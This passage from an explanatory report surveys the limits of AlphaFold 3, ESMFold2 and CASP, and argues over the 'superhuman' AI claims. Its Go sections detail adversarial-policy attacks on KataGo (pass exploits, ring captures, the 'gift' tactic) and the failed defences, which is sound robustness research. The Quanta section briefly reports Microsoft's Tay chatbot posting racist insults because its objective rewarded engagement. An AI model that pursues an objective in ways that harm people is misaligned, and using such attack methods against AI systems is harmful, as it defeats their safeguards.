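Google DeepMind developed AlphaFold 3 with its sister company Isomorphic Labs and released it in 2024. The program predicts the structure of a protein together with the molecules bound to it, including DNA, RNA, ions and small molecules such as drugs. *Fold-switching proteins push the boundaries of conformational ensemble prediction* calls programs like this co-folding models, because they build the protein and its partner at the same time. AlphaFold 3 replaced the Evoformer with the pairformer, which relies less on the alignment, and the structure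 module with a diffusion model. In training, the network learns to remove random noise added to the true positions of the atoms. To predict a structure, it starts from a random cloud of atoms and removes noise in steps. Since this works on single atoms, it suits a drug or a strand of DNA as well as a protein. Different random starts can give different structures, so users often generate many and pick one. The designers also dropped the built-in geometry that made AlphaFold 2 work the same way whatever a protein's orientation, and trained the network on randomly rotated copies instead.

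Two studies from 2025 tested whether co-folding models have learned how binding works or reproduce examples from their training data. Masters, Mahmoud and Lill used CDK2, an enzyme that binds the small molecule ATP. They replaced the residues that hold ATP in place with glycine, the smallest amino acid, which removes nearly all the side-chain contacts. AlphaFold 3 and three similar models still put ATP in the same place. They then filled the site with phenylalanine, a bulky amino acid that should leave no room for ATP, and the predictions were still biased towards the original site.

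These models have to put the ATP somewhere, since the user has asked for a structure that includes it, and they cannot report that it doesn't bind. A program that modeled the chemistry correctly could still have moved the ATP elsewhere or sharply lowered its confidence score. The test is severe, because the altered enzymes are also very different from any found in nature. But using such a model to predict whether a mutation will stop a drug from working is a milder version of the same test.

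The other study, by Škrinjar, Durairaj and colleagues, introduced Runs N' Poses, a benchmark of about 2,600 protein–ligand structures released after the models' training data (a ligand is a molecule that binds to a protein). Accuracy fell as the binding sites and ligands became less similar to those in the training data, and the researchers concluded that the models largely memorise how ligands sit in their sites. Unlike the glycine test, this benchmark uses real complexes, so it is better evidence about ordinary use. Unfamiliar cases might also be harder in themselves, but even then, a test set chosen only by release date overstates the models' accuracy on unfamiliar cases, because many new structures resemble old ones.

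The organisers of the CASP contest similarly reported that in the 2024 round, predictions of ligand complexes often fell short of experimental accuracy, especially when little related data existed (CASP, 2026).

### Calibrating the confidence scores

A wrong prediction does less harm if it comes with a low confidence score. For single chains, AlphaFold 2's pLDDT is usually low where the prediction is wrong, and *Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology*, an overview of the 2024 contest, finds that such estimates have become more reliable. For complexes, the usual score is ipTM, which estimates, on a scale from 0 to 1, how accurately a model has placed the molecules relative to one another.

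*Structural Agreement Indicates Prediction Accuracy For Protein-Ligand Co-Folding* (2026) tested whether ipTM, a confidence score, could identify the correct ligand position among several that a model had generated. For every model tested, choosing by ipTM was little or no better than choosing at random. The scores of correct and incorrect top choices also overlapped, so a high ipTM did not reliably indicate a correct position.

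The ipTM score ranks predictions for protein partners well, but its value is not meant as a probability. In *Calibrating AlphaFold confidence scores for interface quality*, Sagadinov, Viliuga and Elofsson (2026) point out that users often treat an ipTM of 0.8 as an 80% chance of being right. They measured the actual quality of predictions with DockQ, which scores from 0 to 1 how well the predicted contact between two proteins matches the true one. The conventional thresholds are 0.23 for acceptable, 0.49 for medium and 0.80 for high quality.

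Suppose that of 100 predictions with an ipTM of 0.8, 85 are acceptable, 70 reach medium quality and 30 reach high quality (invented figures). No single number can be the probability of all three. Sagadinov and colleagues therefore fit a separate function for each threshold t,

g_t(s) = P(DockQ ≥ t | s),

where s is the confidence score. They use isotonic regression, which requires only that a higher score never gets a lower probability. If the success rates in four bands of rising score are 10%, 40%, 30% and 80%, the method merges the two middle bands, which are in the wrong order, and gives both 35% (if they are of equal size).

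The test used 62,681 AlphaFold 3 predictions for 1,257 complexes of an antibody with its antigen, the molecule it binds. Raw ipTM overestimated how many predictions would succeed, especially at the strict threshold, while the calibrated probabilities were close to the actual success rates.

The calibration did not carry over well to other kinds of protein. A function fitted on general protein complexes did worse than raw ipTM at the two lower thresholds when applied to 304 complexes from the AlphaFold Database. Refitting it on about 30 complexes with known structures was enough to improve on the raw score. A confidence of 0.8 therefore means different things for different groups of proteins, and users need some experimental results from their own field to interpret it.

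### ESMFold2, OpenFold3 and the CASP contests

AlphaFold has had many competitors since 2024. One is OpenFold3, an open-source co-folding model released in October 2025 (Voss, 2026, *OpenFold 3 Pushes Protein AI From Prediction to Design*). In May 2026 Biohub, an institute founded by Mark Zuckerberg and Priscilla Chan, released ESMFold2. It builds on a protein language model, which learned from billions of protein sequences much as a text model learns from sentences. Callaway and Naddaf (2026), in *New protein-folding AI vastly expands on Alphafold's efforts*, report that Biohub used ESMFold2 to predict 1.1 billion structures, over 800 million more than the AlphaFold Database holds.

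Biohub says that ESMFold2 predicts protein complexes better than AlphaFold 3. Other comparisons conflict. Tamarind Bio's *The Open Models that Outperform AlphaFold3* found that ESMFold2 succeeded on 71.1% of 172 antibody-antigen contacts, against a published 47.9% for AlphaFold 3. Tamarind, which offers such models to customers, did not rerun AlphaFold 3. *Co-folding with a Soup of Representations* (2026) compared the models on 18 complexes from the 2024 CASP contest, where AlphaFold 3 led with an average DockQ of 0.51 against 0.45. That is a small sample, but because the two tests cover different kinds of protein, ESMFold2 may well be better at antibodies and worse at larger assemblies.

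Martin Steinegger, a computational biologist in Seoul, told Callaway and Naddaf that his main doubt about ESMFold2 was how well it would handle proteins very different from known ones, since the first ESMFold had been weak there. *Dream-Folding-Bench* (2026) found a similar dependence on existing data in general-purpose coding agents, which predict structures reasonably well with access to databases and much worse without them.

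The CASP contests give the most neutral picture. By CASP16 in 2024, predicting the fold of a single domain was nearly solved. *CASP16 protein monomer structure prediction assessment* reports that the entrants collectively missed no fold. In CASP's own table, the leading group averaged a GDT of 87.6 over 84 domains and scored above 50 on 83 of them. Complexes were much harder. According to *Assessment of Protein Complex Predictions in CASP16*, more than 30% of the targets were highly challenging, and each group got only about a quarter of those right. The organisers saw signs of a plateau. They also found that deep learning was usually no better than classical methods at predicting RNA and DNA structures, and that both approaches failed badly without a related structure to start from.

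For CASP17, in 2026, the organisers therefore chose categories in which deep learning had done poorly, including immune complexes, ligands and proteins with few relatives. The contest had 269 registered groups, by CASP's count. The results came out at a conference in Rome in late November. Mao and Yang (2026), reporting for the Chinese news agency Xinhua, say that a joint team from Nankai University and the National Supercomputer Center in Tianjin came first in several categories, including single proteins, immune complexes, protein complexes overall and estimating the accuracy of models. The account comes from the Tianjin centre itself and gives rankings without scores, so it doesn't show how large the lead was.

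### What a winning combination means for the hand-design claim

EnsembleFold, the Nankai and Tianjin team's system, widens the search for related sequences, runs several prediction engines in parallel, then assesses the candidates and selects one. People designed this procedure, so the win could seem to support the hand-design claim.

Programs now predict a protein's shape from its sequence, which experts once tried to do by writing formulas. Most groups at CASP16 relied on AlphaFold as their core engine, and the best improved on its standard settings with better alignments, better choices of which part of a protein to model, and far more samples. Experts now contribute by managing the prediction programs.

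Part of the gain requires no knowledge of proteins. If three engines each predict a complex correctly half the time and err independently, at least one of them is right 1 − 0.5³ = 87.5% of the time. The true figure is lower because real engines share training data and so make many of the same mistakes. The team also had to recognise the right candidate, and its first places in estimating accuracy suggest that it was good at this. It had one of China's largest supercomputers to generate candidates.

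D-I-TASSER, an earlier program by the Nankai team's co-leader Wei Zheng and others, is a better example of using expert knowledge in the prediction itself. It combines constraints predicted by neural networks with a statistical energy function, a formula derived from known structures. Nankai University (2025) says D-I-TASSER surpasses AlphaFold 3, and ShanghaiTech University's *Integrative Structure Prediction of Biomolecules and Their Complexes* (2025) reports that it models 81% of the domains in human proteins with high accuracy. The developers ran these benchmarks themselves. If the results hold, they support Marcus's position that deep learning works best alongside other tools. They do not support the claim that learned methods lose to expert ones, because D-I-TASSER depends on its learned constraints. In CASP16, classical methods matched learned ones only for RNA and DNA.

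### Prediction and explanation

AlphaFold predicts the final shape of a protein chain, not how the chain folds into it. The network produces intermediate structures as it calculates, but it starts with every residue at the same point, which no real chain does. Its high-confidence wrong predictions are not reliable guides to folding either. For the end of the protein RfaH that switches shape, AlphaFold 2 predicted a mixture of helix and strand that could be mistaken for a folding intermediate. Chakravarty and colleagues compared it with the intermediate found in experiments, and one part that was a hairpin of strands in the prediction tends towards a helix in the real intermediate.

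The no-explanation claim is therefore right about folding. *The Epistemology of AI-driven Science*, a paper on AlphaFold in the philosophy of science, notes that no one knows a general principle that explains how proteins fold, and that AlphaFold's success has not led scientists to one. The paper asks whether its predictions can then count as scientific knowledge, and sets out three claims that can't all be true:

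1. AlphaFold can produce scientific knowledge.
2. A prediction that no one has tested is not scientific knowledge unless it follows from a theory, law or mechanism that is.
3. Scientific knowledge cannot be strongly opaque, meaning that no human knows it or has any way to get at it.

The second claim is meant to separate AlphaFold from astronomy. Scientists know that Halley's comet will return in 2061 because a known theory implies it. On this view, knowing that AlphaFold is usually right is like knowing that a lottery ticket will probably lose, which is not the same as knowing that it will lose. Someone who holds all the traditional views would give up the first claim, but the paper gives up the third. It follows the philosopher Alexander Bird, who holds that science can know things no individual scientist knows, and concludes that AlphaFold may have worked out a principle that is part of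 science even though nobody can read it.

The lottery comparison is weaker than it looks because every ticket has the same chance, whereas AlphaFold's confidence scores help distinguish good predictions from bad ones. Large errors occur in 10% of the residues it rates highest and 77% of those it rates lowest. The paper also says that no standard validation can establish AlphaFold's reliability on unknown structures, but CASP does so for a sample every two years. These points strengthen the case for trusting a prediction but don't explain it, and any claim that AlphaFold contains a hidden principle of folding must account for the evidence from fold-switching proteins.

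Rowbottom, Peden and Curtis-Trudel (2024), in *Does the no miracles argument apply to AI?*, take another approach to the hidden principle. The no-miracles argument defends scientific theories on the grounds that their predictions succeed so often that it would be a miracle if the theories were not roughly true. Rowbottom and colleagues argue that if this works for theories, a version of it works for systems such as AlphaFold 2.

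They first repair the argument. Let T mean that a theory is approximately true and S that it predicts successfully, and suppose that P(S|T) = 0.9 and P(S|¬T) = 0.1. It is tempting to conclude that a successful theory is probably true, but that depends on how common true theories are. If only 1% are true, a successful one has a probability of 0.009/(0.009 + 0.099), or about 8%. The repaired version estimates that share from the rate r at which theories in the field succeed:

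P(T) = (r − 0.1) / (0.9 − 0.1).

If 30% of them succeed, P(T) = 0.25, and the probability that a successful theory is true is 0.9 × 0.25/0.3 = 75%.

Rowbottom and colleagues adapt this argument to neural networks. A network contains no sentences that could be true or false, so they replace truth with accuracy, in the sense that a map can be accurate. Some philosophers hold that only a being with intentions can represent anything, but Rowbottom and colleagues answer that a network can represent the world as a brain does. A network also contains no separate theory, so they apply the argument to everything it uses to turn inputs into outputs. They claim only that the argument is as good for AlphaFold as for theories, not that it is sound. A critic of the argument about theories could take this as a reason to reject both.

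If the success rate r is 15% instead of 30%, the 75% falls to 37.5%, so it matters which predictions one counts. AlphaFold 2 succeeds so often on the folds of single domains that it very probably represents something accurate about them, which agrees with Roney and Ovchinnikov's experiment. It mostly fails on proteins with two folds, and the argument gives no reason to think that it represents their energies.

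An accurate representation explains nothing to people who cannot interpret it. Rowbottom and colleagues conclude from this that if success is a sign of accurate models hidden in a network, scientists have a reason to look for ways to access them.

Pearl's distinction between observing and intervening helps explain the binding-site failures. AlphaFold 3 learned mostly from proteins that survived natural selection. Among these, a chain that looks like an ATP-binding enzyme nearly always binds ATP, because cells whose enzymes lost that ability tended to die out. The glycine test changes the binding site, and by Pearl's rule we can't predict the effect of that change from the natural pattern alone. The PDB does include many proteins that laboratories have mutated, so the training data contain some interventions, but these usually change a few residues and rarely a whole binding site.

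A predicted structure can still help people explain things other than folding. A biologist who sees in the structure that a mutation lies where two proteins touch has a plausible explanation for how it causes disease, and can test it by changing that residue in the laboratory. Terwilliger and colleagues value predictions partly because they can suggest how a protein works and which experiment would check it.

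## 2022 to 2026: Amateur-level tactics defeat superhuman Go programs

Researchers picked by hand the altered binding sites on which AlphaFold 3 made errors. In Go, the search can be more systematic, because a second program can play against the first and learn which positions it handles badly. Wang, Gleave and colleagues used this method against KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023). Their attacking program won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at a setting stronger than any human player, although amateurs can beat the attacking program.

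### Training an opponent for KataGo

KataGo, which David Wu published in 2019, learns by self-play, much as AlphaGo Zero did. By 2022 its training had used the equivalent of more than 15,000 days on one graphics processor. Wang and colleagues kept KataGo's network fixed and trained a new network, starting from random weights, on games against it. They used only the new network's turns as training examples, because they wanted it to beat KataGo, not imitate it.

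An ordinary Go program searches as if its opponent would choose the moves it would choose itself, whereas the attacker's search takes the opponent's moves from KataGo's network. The team therefore had to be able to run that network on any position, but did not need to see its weights. Since a beginner that loses every game learns slowly, the attacker first played early, weak versions of KataGo, then stronger versions, and then versions with more search as its results improved.

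The first attacker exploited the rule that a game of Go ends when both players pass in turn. KataGo's network, playing without search, passed while some of the attacker's stones were still inside its territory. Under the computer rules that KataGo trained on, territory containing those stones did not count toward its score. The attacker then passed too, and it won 99.9% of its games. Its training used 0.13% as much computation as KataGo's. These wins were close to a technicality, since human players normally agree to remove such stones before counting.

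The team then added a rule that forbade KataGo to pass while passing could still change the result, and the attacker lost all 1,000 games against the new version. A second round of training, which took 2,223 processor days, about 14% as many as KataGo's own training, produced a different tactic.

### The ring that KataGo misjudges

In Go, neighbouring stones of one colour form a group, and a player captures a group by filling every empty point next to it. A group that encloses two separate eyes can never be captured, because the opponent cannot fill both at once.

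The attacker starts with a small group in an area where KataGo is strong, and KataGo surrounds it with stones that join into a closed ring. *Adversarial policies in Go*, the project's website, describes how the attacker then places stones around the outside of the ring. If the ring doesn't have two eyes, its survival depends on whether KataGo captures the inner group before the attacker fills the last empty points around the ring. An amateur can follow this by counting the points. KataGo gets many chances to save the ring but usually plays elsewhere until it is too late, and losing that many stones at once decides the game.

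KataGo badly misjudges the position. For most of the game, it typically estimates its chance of winning at more than 99%, and this estimate often collapses just one move before the capture. The attacker's estimates change much more slowly.

In a comment on *Beyond the Board*, a summary of later work on the attacks, KataGo's developer attributes the error to the training data. KataGo learns ordinary fights between groups fairly well because they are common in self-play, but rings are rare, and what the network learns from ordinary fights does not carry over to them well enough. There are also an enormous number of possible ring positions, since rings differ in size, in the eyes they contain and in the state of the groups around them.

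### More search and other programs

Wang and colleagues tested the attacker against KataGo with different amounts of search. The attacker always used 600 visits (simulations in the tree search) per move.

| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

The researchers estimate that KataGo is much stronger than the best human players at 4,096 visits. Ten million visits take over an hour per move on a powerful home computer. The last two rates rest on only 50 games each, so the true figure at ten million visits could be anywhere from about 58% to 83%. Even 58% would be a remarkable score for a player that loses to amateurs. Search helps KataGo, but probably less than usual, because the networks that misjudge the ring also guide the search.

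Searching beyond 600 visits did not help the attacker, which suggests that it doesn't win by calculating further ahead than KataGo. The attacker beats KataGo, KataGo beats professionals, and amateurs beat the attacker. Elo ratings can't represent this cycle because they assume that playing strength fits on a single scale. Under the Elo formula, the attacker's 97.3% score corresponds to a lead of about 620 points over KataGo, which would place it far above the best professionals.

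Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur who co-wrote the paper, learned to use the tactic himself by studying the attacker's games. Without computer help during play, he won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on the KGS server. He won even after giving the bot nine handicap stones, an advantage with which a human professional would practically never lose. He also beat KataGo and another program, Leela Zero, when each used 100,000 visits a move.

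Other programs have the same weakness. The attacker had trained only against KataGo, and without further training it won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo. It won so few partly because its search still predicted KataGo's replies instead of its new opponent's. People adapted better, and used ring attacks to beat ELF OpenGo, Leela Zero, Sai and FineArt, a program from the Chinese company Tencent.

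### Three attempted repairs

KataGo's developer responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of the program's self-play games from ring positions. The original attacker's win rate fell steadily, and it won none of 50 games against a May 2023 network that used just 32 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker for another 1,155 processor days, about half the computation used in its original training, and it won 47% of its games against the same network at 4,096 visits.

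Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this defence further, along with two of their own. Each attacker in the table trained against the version it faced.

| Version of the program | Visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023, with ring positions in training | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024, with more such positions | 65,536 | 56% |
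| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| New program with a transformer network | 65,536 | 78% |

The December 2023 network had received more than twice as much of this special training as the May 2023 network, but a new attacker still won two-thirds of their games. KataGo's developer added the new attacks to the training positions in February 2024, but another attacker then won most of its games against the May 2024 network with a larger, longer ring.

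Another attacker found a weakness that involves no ring. KataGo gives up two stones unnecessarily and needs to capture one stone in return, but that capture would repeat an earlier board position, which the rules forbid. One of the attacker's dead groups then comes back to life, and KataGo loses. This "gift" attack won 91% of games against the December 2023 network at 512 visits, a search setting at which KataGo is already superhuman, although more search is a better defense against it than against ring attacks. KataGo's developer found that the network's predictions did not change when he changed the repetition rule. He guesses that similar shapes appear in ordinary games where the rule makes no difference, so the network learned to treat them all as harmless.

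The second defence was an arms race in nine rounds. In each round, the researchers trained KataGo against the latest attacker and then trained the attacker against the improved KataGo. The defender learned to beat every earlier attacker, usually more than 95% of the time at 256 visits. But the final attacker, which had used 26% as much computation as the defender, won 42% of its games against the final defender at 65,536 visits. Like all its predecessors, it used rings. A person would hardly notice the differences between these attacks and would find them about equally easy to defend against.

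An attacker trained separately against the final defender won 81% of its games at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096, so the arms race made the program harder to beat. The 4% win rate does not prove that the defender is safe, because it could reflect a poor attacker. Three of the earlier defenders had also looked fairly secure against the attackers trained to beat them, but the final attacker beat them all.

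The third defence tested whether convolutional layers, which most strong Go programs use, cause the weakness. KataGo's developer had suggested that a convolutional network might learn a local method for judging whether a group is safe that fails on large groups. Tseng and colleagues therefore trained a Go program with a transformer, which can relate distant points directly. They estimated that it matched top human players at 32,768 visits, but with twice as many visits it still lost 78% of its games to a ring attacker. It misjudged rings even on an 11 by 11 board. Convolution is therefore not the only cause, and the researchers now suspect self-play itself. A program that plays only opponents like itself may never need to build rings or learn how to attack them.

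### Average-case and worst-case quality

Tseng and colleagues distinguish how well a system does on average from how well it does in the worst case. For a Go program, let ℓ(s) be the chance of winning that its move gives away in position s, compared with the best move. Its average error over positions from ordinary games, D, is

E_{s∼D}[ℓ(s)],

and its worst-case error is the maximum of ℓ(s) over all positions that an opponent can bring about. The first number can be tiny while the second is close to 1.

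Suppose a program makes 100 moves a game and chooses badly in one of every 100,000 positions that come up in ordinary games (invented figures). It meets such a position about once in 1,000 games, so the flaw barely affects its results. But an opponent who knows how to steer the game towards these positions can reach one in nearly every game. KataGo's record is similar. Professionals and enthusiasts used it for years to analyse their games, and Wang and colleagues know of nobody who had exploited these flaws before.

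Game theorists measure a program's worst case by its exploitability, which is how much more often the best possible opponent would beat the program than it would beat a perfect player. Two perfect players who share the colours equally each win half their games, so an attacker that wins 97.3% shows an exploitability of at least 0.473, out of a maximum of 0.5. After the nine-round arms race, the attacker's 81% win rate against the program at 512 visits shows an exploitability of at least 0.31. Its 42% win rate at 65,536 visits shows none because it is below half, but those wins still came from blunders that an amateur would avoid. Tseng and colleagues therefore also test whether a program is "human robust", meaning that nobody can lead it into a losing mistake that a person would not make. None of their defended programs met this standard.

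Solving part of the board exactly is a more direct way to find bad judgements. *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers* (2025) applies programs that prove whether a group can survive, which gives an exact answer to compare with a network's estimate. The paper lists the attacks on KataGo and ELF OpenGo's mistakes on ladders among the known flaws of programs in AlphaZero's tradition. Such proofs cover only local problems, so they cannot provide exact answers for whole games.

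*When Actions Disappear* (2026) studied a harsher attack on self-play programs, mostly in small versions of poker. The attacker removes some of the program's legal moves at chosen moments. In the main family of poker games, deliberate removals did 2.2 times as much damage as random ones in a game with 50 states and 4.8 times as much in one with 5,531. Further training did not repair the weakness. No Go opponent can take away legal moves, so these results are weak evidence about KataGo, but they do add to the evidence that success in self-play doesn't guarantee good play under unusual conditions.

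### Marcus's and Russell's readings

In *David beats Go-liath*, Marcus (2023) takes the attack as confirming his earlier doubts about whether AlphaGo understood Go deeply or relied on huge amounts of data, and how it would cope with styles of play outside its training. He cites the Financial Times report that Pelrine won 14 of 15 games against a top program, and concludes that we can never be sure such systems will extend what they know to new circumstances. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and a co-author of the attack paper, told the newspaper that "we've been far too hasty to ascribe superhuman levels of intelligence to machines".

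The later experiments support Marcus better than the match he wrote about does. Any player could lose once to an unfamiliar tactic, but KataGo practised against rings for more than a year and still lost to slightly different ones. His 1997 networks failed in much the same way, learning the even numbers they had seen and some others of the same kind, but not the rule.

Russell's remark depends on what "superhuman" means. *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, reserves the word for programs with no weakness that people can exploit, which excludes those that blunder away positions a weak player could win. Most researchers use it for any program that beats the best people in ordinary games, as Russell's own paper does in its title.

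### Human blind spots and the 2026 match

A defender of the programs can reply that human experts have blind spots too. KataGo's developer notes that many fights between groups are hard even for professionals who have studied them all their lives, and AlphaGo Zero found corner sequences that professionals had overlooked. Nobody has tested a professional the way Wang and colleagues tested KataGo, by keeping the player's strategy fixed while an opponent practised against it for thousands of processor days. Such an opponent might well find a weakness.

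The reply is fair, but people recover from this kind of mistake much faster. Tseng and colleagues report that novices can learn to defend against rings from a short explanation. A professional who lost a large group this way would probably watch for it in the next game, while a program with fixed weights has the same weakness in every game.

The reply is also right that KataGo is stronger in ordinary play. In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo of South Korea, the world's top-ranked player, lost his first game against KataGo but won the match 2–1, with a two-stone handicap in his favour in every game. Cheon (2026), in the South Korean newspaper Segye Ilbo, calls him the first professional to beat KataGo in an official game. Shin had five hours of thinking time, then 30 seconds a move. KataGo had 20 seconds a move and, according to the Chinese newspaper Yangcheng Evening News (2026), could not calculate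 during his turns.

The Hong Kong Economic Journal (2026) reports that Shin began the final game 18.5 points ahead, with an estimated 99% chance of winning. Lantz (2026), in *Go Lives*, rates the two-stone handicap lower, as only a slight advantage worth roughly one extra move at the start. Someone who played as well as KataGo would almost never lose from Shin's starting position, but Shin lost one of the three games. The match still suggests that KataGo's lead over the best human, at 20 seconds a move, is smaller than many people had assumed, though three games are too few to measure it.

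Shin won the last game by 11.5 points without a trick like the ring. Seoul Shinmun (2026) attributes the win to avoiding fights and securing territory. The Yangcheng Evening News explains that players are cautious because, when a program starts a fight, they assume it has already calculated the outcome. Professionals therefore avoid the fights in which KataGo is normally strongest, while Pelrine won by starting a kind of fight that KataGo reliably misjudges.

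### Which versions of the claim gain support

These defeats most strongly support the claim that machine learning only matches patterns, although AlphaZero's play had already shown that this is not always true. Even with search, KataGo could not work out the consequences of a simple encirclement, and training on examples taught it to handle those rings but not rings in general. Its judgement is excellent in the kinds of positions it learned through self-play, but can be worse than an amateur's elsewhere. Both players see the whole board, so in those positions the amateur makes the better inference from the same evidence.

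The human-ceiling claim gains nothing. KataGo's mistakes do not come from copying people, and the best human player needed a handicap to win.

The attacks give the hand-design claim a little support. One hand-written rule about passing stopped the first attack completely, while none of the learned defences stopped the ring attack. KataGo also receives a hand-made input that marks stones caught in ladders, which were the weakness of ELF OpenGo. A rule about rings would be harder to write, because whether a ring is safe depends on everything around it. Programs built mainly from such rules were also far weaker than AlphaGo in ordinary play, so the attacks are a reason to add expert knowledge to a learned program, not to replace its judgement.

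## 2023 to 2026: General-purpose models and the limits of narrow success

KataGo plays Go better than any person in ordinary games, but it can do nothing else. Language models, which are neural networks trained to predict text, can attempt almost any task that people put into words, but in 2023 they did most of them only moderately well. That year, researchers at Google DeepMind proposed a scheme that covers both kinds of system.

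### Performance and generality

In *Position*, Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) call their scheme "Levels of AGI" (artificial general intelligence). They rate performance by comparing a system with adults who have the relevant skill, so a program that writes English is compared only with people who can write English. They rate generality by the range of tasks on which the system reaches that performance.

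| Level | Standard | Narrow systems | General systems in September 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2 |
| 2, Competent | At least as good as half of skilled adults | Siri, Watson | None |
| 3, Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly, DALL-E 2 | None |
| 4, Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None |
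| 5, Superhuman | Better than everyone | AlphaFold, AlphaZero, Stockfish | None |

The placements are approximate. To reach a level, a general system has to perform at that level on most tasks, including learning new skills. ChatGPT was only at Level 1 because it was unreliable in mathematics and matters of fact, though it wrote short essays competently. Finding tasks that people can typically do and a system can't is enough to show that the system falls short of a general level. AlphaZero clearly falls short, since its chess network accepts only chess positions.

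Morris and colleagues place AlphaFold at Level 5 because it predicts a protein's structure from its sequence better than the world's top scientists. The comparison is accurate but odd, because no scientist could do this by eye, and scientists who have X-ray measurements still do better than AlphaFold. AlphaZero's place at Level 5 holds for ordinary play, but the amateurs' wins against KataGo show how much that qualification can matter.

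The scheme also ignores how a system works, because Morris and colleagues argue that a definition of AGI should concern what a system can do. A program that only matched patterns but was always right would therefore get the top rating. Someone who thinks intelligence requires a certain kind of reasoning will reject the scheme for this reason, whatever the test results.

### The argument against a human ceiling

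In April 2025 Google DeepMind used the same systems as evidence about AI as a whole. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, set out the company's plan for preventing severe harm from advanced AI. The plan assumes that AI will not stop improving once it matches the most capable people, and they give three reasons for this:

- AI already outperforms people at several clearly defined tasks. Their examples are chess, the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, Go, shogi and protein structure prediction.
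- AI systems are becoming more general, so superhuman ability should appear in more and more tasks.
- They looked for a reason of principle why progress should stop at the human level, and found none.

The game and protein results refute the claim that AI can never do better than people at anything, even though the systems are narrow and don't work as people do. Shah and colleagues argue that this difference is a strength, because systems like AlphaZero and AlphaFold that reach their answers in ways very unlike human thought need not have human limits.

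Superhuman performance on some tasks is not enough to support a conclusion about all abilities, because those tasks are not a random sample. Researchers chose Go and protein structure partly because progress was easy to measure. Generalizing from them to other tasks depends on the trend towards general systems, which in April 2025 were still well below experts on many tasks. Shah and colleagues' strongest example was OpenAI's o1, which ranked in the 89th percentile on a set of competitive programming questions. General-purpose models have improved a great deal since, so this part of the argument is now stronger.

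They describe their evidence that no barrier exists as "somewhat anecdotal", since they searched for one and found none. That would be weak support for a forecast, but it may be enough for a safety plan, which only has to treat superhuman AI as a serious possibility. If such AI arrives, people will no longer be able to check its work unaided, so the plan includes using AI to help them.

They compare the rating of the strongest chess program in 2024, 3643, with Magnus Carlsen's record of 2882 and expect the program to win 98.8% of the time. The Elo formula does give 98.8% for a gap of 761 points, but the figure doesn't mean much. The program earned its rating against other programs and Carlsen earned his against people, so the two ratings aren't on the same scale. Nobody doubts that the program is much stronger, but these ratings can't be used to work out exactly how much stronger.

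### What Go and protein structure have in common

Go and protein structure prediction each have a score for judging answers, a fixed question, and either plentiful data or a perfect simulator. Many problems lack at least one of these.

Quanta Magazine's *Why Artificial Intelligence Like AlphaZero Has Trouble With the Real World* (2018) explains why the score matters. AlphaZero could learn to win because every game ended in a clear result, and AlphaFold's training program could measure how far each predicted atom was from its true position. A self-driving car needs a much more complicated objective that weighs speed against traffic law and human life. The computer scientist Pedro Domingos gives Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in 2016, as an example of a badly chosen objective. Tay's objective was to engage people, which racist insults did best, and Microsoft withdrew it in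 less than a day.

A simulator lets a system practise as much as it needs. AlphaGo Zero could play millions of games in a few days because a computer programmed with the rules of Go can reproduce the game perfectly. Chelsea Finn, who was then using AI to control robot arms, told Quanta Magazine that all the game results came from settings with a perfect simulator. A robot arm trained in simulation learns the basic physics but not the details of touching a surface, so it still has to practise with real bottle caps.

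Nobody has a perfect simulator of proteins. The Quanta article suggested that a program might learn to fold them as a game, by trying to beat its own best score. People had been doing something similar since 2008 in the online game Foldit. AlphaFold succeeded instead by learning from the PDB, which laboratories had spent more than fifty years filling with solved structures. That archive was small by the standards of deep learning, but the knowledge of proteins built into AlphaFold's design helped make up for it.

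This may be why so few systems have repeated AlphaFold's success in other sciences. Most fields have no archive like the PDB, and their data are raw measurements that nobody has explained yet. Researchers have to build the right knowledge into the model, which requires people who understand both the science and machine learning. Text is easier to learn from because its writers have already interpreted the things they describe.

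Hidden information, which chess and Go lack, matters less than people thought in 2018. It makes a problem harder, but a clear score and unlimited practice can make up for that. The Quanta article treated it as a serious obstacle, but the program Libratus had already finished $1.7 million ahead of four professional poker players after twenty days of play, and AlphaStar later beat professionals at StarCraft II.

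One can test whether the conditions matter by comparing two problems that differ mainly in one of them. Predicting the shape of a single protein meets all the conditions, and CASP's entrants had nearly solved it by 2024. Predicting how an antibody attaches to its target has the same kind of score and an equally fixed question, but weaker evidence. An antibody develops within weeks in one body, so it and its target have no long shared history of linked mutations for AlphaFold to find in an alignment. *Assessment of Protein Complex Predictions in CASP16* describes these targets as especially hard. Newer programs have since done better on antibodies, so the weaker evidence slowed progress but didn't stop it.

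Cancer treatment meets none of these conditions. IBM's Watson beat the *Jeopardy!* champion Ken Jennings in 2011. Each clue in that game has one correct answer, which someone has usually written down. By 2018 its successor, Watson for Oncology, was struggling to recommend treatments for individual patients. The result of a treatment may take years to appear, and no one learns how the same patient would have done on a different drug. Doctors also have to decide which questions to ask, such as whether to order another test.

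### General-purpose models at chess

Language models are trained on a lot of writing about chess, but for years they played it badly. In August 2025 Kaggle, a Google company that runs machine-learning contests, held an exhibition tournament among eight of them. OpenAI's o3 beat xAI's Grok 4 by 4–0 in the final, where Grok repeatedly lost its queen. Both models are now more than a year old, so the exhibition is weak evidence of how well current models play.

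Current models can also write and run programs, which makes their chess ability harder to test. A model could install Stockfish and pass on its superhuman moves, but these would be evidence about Stockfish's judgement, not the language model's. Tests of such models on proteins have the same problem, and the results depend heavily on which tools the researchers allow.

### Predicting protein structures

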